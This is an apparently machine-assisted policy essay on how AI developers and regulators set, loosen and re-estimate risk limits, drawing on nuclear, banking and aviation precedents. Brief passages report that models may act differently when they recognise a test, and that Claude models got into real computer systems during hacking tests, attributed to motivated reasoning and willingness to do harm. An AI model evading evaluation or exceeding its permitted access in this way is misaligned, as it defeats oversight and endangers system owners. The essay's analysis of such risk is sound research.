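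AI also has no long record of disasters to count. An agency that had to prove a significant risk for each model, as OSHA must for each chemical, might be unable to act until many people had been hurt, and by then the developer might have withdrawn the model. Behrens and Özcan found that companies in nuclear power, medicines and aviation must instead show that their products are safe. That arrangement avoids this problem, but a company may be unable to prove that a harmless model is safe.

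Nuclear power is the closest of the three to AI, since its regulators also worry about accidents too rare to estimate from past cases and rely on models of how a failure could unfold. But a reactor keeps much the same design for decades, and its operator needs permission for major changes, though not for every minor one.

The older cases may also be a poor guide to whether an outdated AI limit is too loose or too strict. Research on soot and silica mostly uncovered more harm, so unrevised limits were too loose. An AI limit could become too loose as models grow more capable, or too strict as safeguards improve.

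A faster procedure would help with both errors but remove some protection. EPA's long reviews delayed every cut in the soot limit, but they also prevented a new administration from restoring the old limit at will. A regulator able to tighten an AI limit within a week could loosen it just as quickly after an election, unless the law made loosening harder.

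## Whether a limit should loosen when competitors take more risk

Several AI developers have reserved the right to loosen their risk limits if competitors take more risk. They have a better case for doing so than a factory would for breaking a pollution limit because its neighbour pollutes more, which is not usually an acceptable defence.

The argument depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a system poses after safeguards, whatever others do. Marginal risk is only the risk the system adds to that from other systems already available.

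Attackers use the more capable version of the AI service for 100 attempts at serious harm a year. One in ten would succeed with the model's help, so a filter that stops 90 of the attempts keeps the expected harm at one. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, the 90 blocked attackers can go there instead. If they all do, they cause nine harms with the rival's model, and the world suffers ten harms a year whether or not the operator keeps its filter. Without the filter, the service's absolute risk would be ten harms a year and its marginal risk would be zero.

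The result depends on how many attackers switch. If only 30 of the 90 do, keeping the filter means four harms in total and dropping it means ten. Some attackers may not know about the rival's model or may lack the skill to run it.

Developers also make an argument that does not depend on attackers switching. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Outsiders cannot check a forecast that rivals will race ahead the way they can check whether a rival has released a dangerous model.

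Either argument can lead a developer to accept more harm from its own system, which resets its risk budget. The developer may claim that the world's total risk stays the same, but nobody has set a budget for that total.

### What the developers' clauses allow

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains the most explicit permission to loosen. It applies when another developer releases a system that reaches either of the framework's two capability levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

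- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties the minimum to the less careful company. If OpenAI's filter stopped 90% of attempts and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could meet this condition with a filter that stopped 25%. The first condition is stricter, but OpenAI judges whether its own changes meet it and does not specify how large an increase counts as "meaningful". In the AI service example, dropping the filter would meet the first condition if all 90 blocked attackers switched, and clearly fail if only 30 did.

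OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that step, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision without any announcement. But the lower of OpenAI's two biological thresholds has a fixed baseline. A model reaches that threshold by giving novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, so rivals' later releases cannot change the comparison.

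The competitor clause remains part of OpenAI's formal standard, though the framework that OpenAI is writing may change it. OpenAI also uses a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Its passage on accepting the risk that remains after safeguards does not mention competitors, but OpenAI must record why it finds a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

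Anthropic's version 3.0 has an appendix of three commitments that depend on competitors. In them, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
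| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more effort or money | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

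All three commitments push Anthropic towards more caution. But neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. The first would rarely apply if Amodei is right that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

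The policy sets separate rules for cases where Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

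The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, but only if the marginal argument plays "a major role". Whether it does is a matter of interpretation for the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve ordinary reports.

Other developers build comparisons with competitors into their assessments. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A rival's release can loosen Meta's "uniquely enable" thresholds without any decision by Meta, because a model is no longer unique once another can do the same. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises this approach for making the assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance".

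### Ten small steps

Suppose developers take turns releasing models. The first creates a 0.4% chance of catastrophe each year. Each later model can do everything the previous one could and a little more, which raises the yearly chance by another 0.4 percentage points. The table compares a marginal limit, which allows a model to add up to 0.5 points to the risk from models already available, with an absolute limit, which allows a model to pose a risk of up to 1%.

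| Release | Added risk (points) | Yearly risk | Marginal limit of 0.5 points | Absolute limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.4% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.2% | Allowed | Stopped |
| Tenth | 0.4 | 4.0% | Allowed | Stopped |

When all ten developers follow the marginal limit, the yearly risk reaches 4%. If it stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 34%. If every developer had kept to the absolute limit, the risk would have stopped at 0.8% a year, or about 8% over a decade.

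Each developer's marginal risk figure was accurate, and the figures would help anyone trying to work out which release made matters worse. But nobody limits the total risk from all the releases.

An absolute limit on each model can also fail because, like separate budgets for ten companies, it does not cap the total risk. If the ten models each created a separate danger of 0.4%, all would pass. Only a limit on the combined risk, here one percentage point, would stop the third release. The first two developers would have used 0.8 points, leaving too little for an equally careful third, so somebody would have to decide who gets to use the allowance.

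### Choosing what to compare with

Marginal risk is the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and developers choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper by Williams and colleagues, which defines marginal risk this way and discusses how companies measure their models against competitors'. When companies do this, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it, a "boiling frog" effect they take from Alaga and Chen.

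NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated the erosion on one shuttle flight as evidence that the next flight could tolerate it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the same danger in AI as a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks". It finds that most safety frameworks compare new models with earlier AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. Someone at NASA could at least have added up the damage from one flight to the next, but when ten companies each take a little more risk, each can truthfully claim that its own increase was small.

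The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as internet searches but rejects comparison with every available model, because models without sufficient safeguards have already spread widely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, past incidents and expert advice to estimate the risk when nobody uses a language model, then estimates how much a language model adds. With this kind of baseline, the second release in the example would add 0.8 points and exceed the marginal limit of 0.5.

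The method works differently for loss of control over an AI system, because that danger does not exist without the system. All of the risk is added risk, so a developer cannot make it look smaller by choosing a convenient baseline unless it compares its model with other companies' models.

A fixed baseline can also make developers too cautious. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall it. A developer that compares its model with the tools available in 2021 may therefore withhold something useful while preventing almost no harm. The sensible response is to re-estimate how much each safeguard achieves now that attackers have an alternative, and to publish the absolute risk as well. The public could then tell whether a developer was dropping a safeguard that had stopped working or accepting more total risk because its competitors had.

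### What a lone pause achieves

Defenders of the marginal view object that the absolute limit in the example works only if every developer follows it. If one developer stops before the third release and a rival goes ahead, the risk still rises to 1.2%.

How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on how far behind its rivals are. Suppose it withholds the third model for good, and a rival releases an equivalent three months after the model would have come out. The model would have added 0.4 percentage points of risk a year, so withholding it prevents a quarter of that, or 0.1 points. If the rival is a year behind, withholding it prevents the full 0.4. If the leading developers are as close together as Amodei estimates, one developer stopping alone brings a modest and temporary benefit. A developer that is already behind achieves even less by stopping.

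A delay can do more good than these figures indicate if the developer uses the time to build a safeguard that it then keeps. Rivals may also slow down in response, particularly if the developer publishes the evidence that alarmed it, but the developer cannot count on that.

How much a delay hurts the developer also depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown that August. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. A significant number of projects involving Astra were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost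 and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI still released a version of Astra in November, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced that it would delay its next training run. These delays lasted weeks, while the gaps between developers are months long, so they are evidence against the claim that any delay gives a competitor the lead. They are weak evidence about a year-long pause, during which a developer could lose its customers and the income that pays for its safety research.

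The argument that a developer must keep pace with competitors can justify refusing to promise an indefinite halt, but it is a weak reason to skip a safeguard that takes six weeks to build.

### Why a shared limit would help

Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if two developers both hold back, 3% if one goes ahead and 4% if both do. Each expects the other to go ahead, so each counts only the increase from 3% to 4% as its own doing. Both then go ahead, which makes both predictions correct. Together they raise the risk by three percentage points but accept responsibility for only two.

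A limit that bound both competitors would remove the excuse that the other will go ahead anyway. It could also make safety cheaper. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most dangerous attackers from outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to defend their models against one another.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It also says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

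Without those tools, a developer that kept to a shared limit could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same. Developers also have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. The Paris Call is a discouraging precedent because neither the United States nor China signed it.

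### The antitrust obstacle

American companies also face a legal obstacle, because antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A promise among developers to hold back models until they are safer could look like such an agreement, whatever the motive.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The lawsuit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a common limit.

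Courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs how an agreement helps and harms competition. Safety is hard to weigh in that test because it is not a benefit to competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Antitrust experts disagree about how serious the problem is. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them whether competitors that slow the release of new capabilities for safety need special protection. One thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Others thought existing law could already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from an ordinary cartel.

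Most experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in writing whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance. But a later administration could also withdraw guidance that companies were relying on, perhaps halfway through a joint slowdown.

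Critics outside the panel doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites critics who suspect that the companies' proposals are partly meant to protect them from smaller rivals. The ten-release example gives some support to that suspicion, because a limit on the combined risk would favour whoever released a model first.

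Mills also reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. Sharing a warning about hackers is very different from agreeing how much risk to tolerate, so the exemption would probably not cover a common risk budget. One of the Chamber's experts suggested working through a standards body, which existing law may already allow. Companies could probably defend a common method of measuring risk more easily than a common release date, but with a common method each company could still choose its own limit.

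A limit imposed by government largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason for an outside authority to set the shared limit, and only a weak reason to have no shared limit. But a national law would not bind developers abroad, and the companies it did bind could point to those rivals whenever they wanted a looser limit.

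## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to reset a limit

A developer, a regulator or a formula can adjust a limit sensibly only if somebody can tell when the risk has changed. A flat ban mostly avoids this problem because an inspector can see whether someone has broken it. Every other approach needs an estimate of risk, and for rare and severe harms, even a long record without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

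### What a harmless record proves

Suppose people use a system n times and nobody is harmed. If each use carries the same independent chance of harm, p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

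At 100 million uses a year, the AI service's budget of one serious harm a year allows a risk of 1 in 100 million per use. Showing that the service meets this limit takes 300 million uses without a serious harm, or three years. At 1 billion uses a year, the same budget allows a risk of 1 in a billion per use, which takes 3 billion such uses to show. That still takes three years, because extra users supply evidence faster but also lower the risk allowed per use. By the same arithmetic, showing that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1% a year would take 300 years without one.

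A safe system can easily fail this test. A system with a true risk of 1 in a billion has a 5% chance of completing 3 billion uses without harm, and one that is ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If one harm occurs, the operator would need about 4.7 billion uses in total, instead of 3 billion, to pass.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago with flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no practical test can establish such a rate, as Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for ten years without failing should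 give it only an even chance of running another ten without a failure.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual workaround of combining several components and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two filters each miss 1 attack in 1,000. If they fail independently, together they miss 1 in a million. But if a tenth of the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, they miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Finding out whether the filters fail independently takes about as much testing as measuring the pair directly. AI developers rely on layers like these, and a prompt that works against a model may well work against a filter built from a similar model.

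Showing that a system is dangerous takes much less evidence. If the AI service averages exactly its budget of one harm a year, it has about a 2% chance of causing four or more in a given year. If it averages ten, the chance is 99%. A year's record can therefore expose a tenfold overrun, but only after people have been hurt and someone has traced the harm to the service. Gibbs and Candès's forecasting rule likewise becomes more conservative only after it has made errors.

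### Why the evidence expires

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but a new model has a new p, so the count of uses has to start again. Suppose the operator replaces its model every eight weeks. At 1 billion uses a year, each version gets about 154 million uses. If none of those uses causes serious harm, the upper bound on p is about 1 in 51 million, which is compatible with almost 20 serious harms a year. The record of earlier versions gives some reassurance if the new one is similar, but someone has to judge how similar it is.

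New attackers can also make old evidence useless, even if the model stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard did not cover some of Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Even if all 133 million chats were harmless, the resulting upper bound on the rate of harmful chats, 1 in 44 million, would apply to contractors doing their jobs, not to terrorists. Attacks also aren't independent, because once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it the same day, however many harmless uses came before.

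The gap also undermined an earlier estimate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering the gap. This was a re-estimate, made because the company had been wrong about a fact.

Test results can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, even thousands of good test results would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use.

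### Estimating the risk from its parts

Nobody can measure a very small risk directly, but evaluators can measure its components and combine them. In the AI service example, one use in a million is an attempt at serious harm, and the service stays within budget at 100 million uses if no more than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. Testers playing the attackers could show this with 300 failed attempts, instead of 300 million harmless uses. But this method depends on knowing how many attackers there are and on finding testers as skilled as they are.

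*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes combining such components in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written emails or the strength of a company's filters. Each variable has several possible states. Arrows show which variables influence which others, and a table for each variable gives the probability of each of its states, given the states of the variables that influence it. The inputs can include tests of AI models, records of past attacks, intelligence on criminals and expert opinion.

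A small network that models phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, shows how the calculation works. The first two figures are invented, and the third comes from an experiment that the Berkeley researchers cite.

1. AI personalises 30% of phishing emails.
2. Filters let through 20% of the personalised emails and 10% of the ordinary ones.
3. Recipients click on 54% of the personalised emails that arrive and 12% of the ordinary ones.

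The chance that a phishing email gets a click is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.12, or about 4.1%. If criminals increase their use of AI from 30% to 60% of their emails, the chance rises to 7.0%. An analyst can also work backwards from a click. With AI use at 30%, there is a 79% chance that AI had personalised an email that was clicked. The same method can be used to compare defences. With AI use at 60%, a filter that let through only 5% of the personalised emails would cut the chance of a click from 7.0% to 2.1%.

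The Berkeley researchers want a full-sized network to give the probability that a threat is, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable, and to update it as evidence arrives. That would suit a rule that adjusts safeguards automatically. But whoever builds the network has a good deal of control over the result, because the researchers suggest treating an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations, depending on how confident the expert is. If the 30% figure is an expert's opinion, and investigators then find that AI personalised 60 of 100 new emails, the updated figure will depend on how many observations the opinion counts as.

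| Weight given to the expert's 30% | New estimate of AI's share | Chance of a click | Against a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 100 emails | 45% | 5.5% | Over |
| Equal to 900 emails | 33% | 4.4% | Within |

Both rows use the same evidence and the same limit. Someone who wanted to stay within the limit could do so just by placing more trust in the expert.

The method is also far from ready. The researchers built only toy networks and present their phishing diagram as an illustration. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. No dataset exists for checking a network's estimates of intolerable risk. There is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers,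 compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, but nobody knows how much more likely the higher score makes a catastrophe.

A network is still better than an unexplained rating because outsiders can see its assumptions and dispute them one at a time. But it can't determine how much risk to accept, which the researchers call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

### Proxies without a stated tolerance

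Developers mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on risk management, from planning to mitigation, and identified unsolved problems at every stage. A model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with, so a model that scores below a threshold in a developer's test might exceed it in a criminal's hands. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list possible kinds of misuse.

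The Berkeley researchers found similar faults in published thresholds for hacking. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them, and it is often unclear whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model used by a novice or an expert. Most divide safe from dangerous at a single point, although the risk rises gradually.

A proxy would be easier to check if developers stated the risk it stood for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of whether they do. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth,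 on governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Analysing and evaluating risk | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

The last column covers how a company defines and arrives at its risk tolerance. No company stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, and none described a process for choosing one. xAI came closer than most, defining a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it gave no acceptable probability. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Ten of the 12 companies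 scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled, so most would be slow to notice that a proxy was out of date.

Some developers have removed figures from their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at key hacking tasks. The later version dropped this measure, and the Berkeley researchers could not find out why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

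The percentages deserve some caution. The SaferAI researchers scored companies' documents, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They deliberately set a high standard, based on the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also helped write the study. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates version 3.0. But the main finding does not depend on how they weighted the criteria, since anyone can check the 12 documents for a probability.

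### JPMorgan's new model

A numerical limit is not enough if the people it restricts also control the measurement. In January 2012 the American bank JPMorgan had a $125 million limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on 95% of trading days. Its Chief Investment Office, which had made large bets on whether companies would default on their debts, had a limit of $95 million. In the middle of the month the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the $125 million limit.

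According to a 2013 investigation by a US Senate subcommittee, the bank first responded by openly raising its bank-wide limit by 12%, to $140 million, until the end of January. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved the increase. Then, in the last days of the month, the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model that the office had developed. The office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its bets were the same as before.

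The bank had a respectable reason to change the model. Staff believed that the old one overstated the risk, and work on the new one had begun before the breach. But the bank's own review later found that the new model relied on someone copying data into spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula was wrong. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 10 to 12, the spreadsheet gave 2/22, or 9%, instead of 2/11, or 18%. This error made the bets look much safer than they were.

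The office then tripled the size of its bets by the end of March, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, well above the $95 million limit.

Although this was formally a re-estimate, because the bank changed the measurement and left the office's limit alone, it had the effect of a reset much larger than the increase Dimon approved. The $95 million limit was chosen under the old model. Under the new model, the same bets would have needed a limit of only about $48 million. The bank could have defended keeping the limit at $95 million if independent reviewers had shown that the old figures were twice as high as they should have been. At the very least, it could have run both models side by side for a few months, as Denney and Pai recommend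 for aircraft when operators redefine what counts as a safeguard failure.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic had a different problem in 2026: its measurements became less informative as its models improved. In February it acknowledged that ruling out its lower threshold for automated research had become more subjective. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None said the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. If nobody in a random sample of 16 holds an opinion, up to 17% of the whole group might still hold it. The survey also collected opinions about the model's abilities rather than measuring them directly.

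METR (2026) found the evidence in the first Risk Report inadequate and recommended a larger survey with differently framed questions and more detailed answer options. It added that later evidence suggested the model could not do research in some key areas.

This was a re-estimate, but accepting weaker evidence can turn into a reset because it makes a developer more likely to miss that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Applying the safeguard anyway is a sensible response when a test stops working.

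Its rating of another risk, that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, rose during the year.

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

The change in August followed several incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised it because it had become less certain.

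Outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was, because Anthropic made its argument mostly in words. It says its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment, and that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they had it. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of undetected misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance, ten times as much.

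The new rating was clearly a re-estimate, and a more credible one than JPMorgan's because it went against Anthropic's interests. It may also have been a reset, but Anthropic has not said whether it would have accepted a "low" risk in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its development work broadly. If "very low" was the most it would have accepted in February, it raised its risk budget by carrying on at "low"; otherwise, only the estimate changed.

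Independent reviewers could press for an answer, but so far they have worked under terms set by the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they expect different terms for future reviews.

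## Splitting the power to tighten from the power to loosen

Developers can tighten a limit within hours, but they gain from loosening it. An outside authority works slowly but has a better claim to decide how much harm the public should bear. One response is to split the decision through a one-way approval rule. The people who run a system may tighten its limit at once, but they need the consent of someone with nothing to gain before they loosen it.

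The rule assumes that being too loose does more harm than being too strict. Suppose the AI service gets 100 million uses a year. If the operator wrongly halves use for a week, it loses about $10,000 in revenue, and the public loses nearly a million uses, which would have saved 0.02 lives on average. If the operator instead wrongly lets serious harms occur at a rate of ten a year for a week, it should expect 0.17 extra serious harms, which no later correction can undo.

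Nuclear and medical regulators have used versions of this rule for years. Bank regulators do nearly the opposite, and their reasons show when the rule would be a mistake.

### What a nuclear operator may change alone

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the calculations that support its safety. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text of the federal rule on departures from that report, known as 10 CFR 50.59. The operator may make a change on its own authority unless the change would:

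- require an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence;
- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of calculation that the safety analysis relies on.

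The operator judges this for itself, but it must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the nuclear regulator, the NRC, a summary at least every 24 months. The rule can also restrict tightening, because even a safer design needs approval if it requires new technical specifications.

The item on methods has an exception that lets an operator alter part of a calculation without permission if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or switch to a method that the NRC has approved for that purpose. So an operator usually needs permission for a revised calculation that makes the plant look safer, but not for one that makes it look more dangerous. JPMorgan's new risk model, which halved the reported risk of unchanged bets, would have failed this test.

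### One request, step by step

When a change does need permission, the operator can support its application with an estimate of the added risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, sorts these requests by how much they add to the yearly chance of reactor core damage.

| Added chance of core damage, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
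|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers a large release of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A request must satisfy both sets of limits.

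A hypothetical nuclear plant has a 40-in-a-million chance of core damage each year. If one of its backup diesel generators breaks down, the operator has three days to repair it before having to shut down the reactor. The operator wants that limit extended to 14 days.

1. The three-day limit is in the technical specifications, so the operator cannot approve the change itself.
2. Its engineers estimate that longer repairs would raise the core-damage risk from 40 to 43 in a million. The addition of 3 in a million falls in the middle band.
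3. The new total is less than half the ceiling of 100 in a million, so the NRC can consider the request.
4. The risk of a large early release would rise from 2 to 2.2 in a million. That is also in the middle band, and below the ceiling of 10 in a million.
5. The engineers vary their assumptions. If a plausible higher figure for power cuts would push the added core-damage risk to 12 in a million, the operator has to explain why that figure does not apply, or offer a further safeguard, such as a portable generator.
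6. NRC staff consider whether the plant would keep enough layers of protection and enough safety margin, which a good risk estimate cannot establish by itself.
7. If the NRC agrees, the operator monitors the generators to check that they remain as reliable as the estimate assumed.

The guide limits both the risk that each change adds and the total risk, which avoids the problem of ten developers each adding a small risk. An operator that started at 40 in a million and added 9 each time could make six such changes, but the seventh would take it over 100. The NRC also asks operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes. It says an operator that combines several changes in one request should not offset a higher risk from fairly common events with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

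The ceiling comes from the nuclear safety goals, and an operator's request does not change it. The guide therefore controls how much of the tolerated risk each plant may use but, strictly speaking, does not reset the tolerated amount.

The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, have allowed larger increases in risk while still protecting the public adequately. It chose to permit only small ones because estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI. The NRC also keeps some discretion by treating the lines between the bands as "intentionally blurry". Operators who approve their own changes have no such discretion and must apply to the NRC if they exceed the figures.

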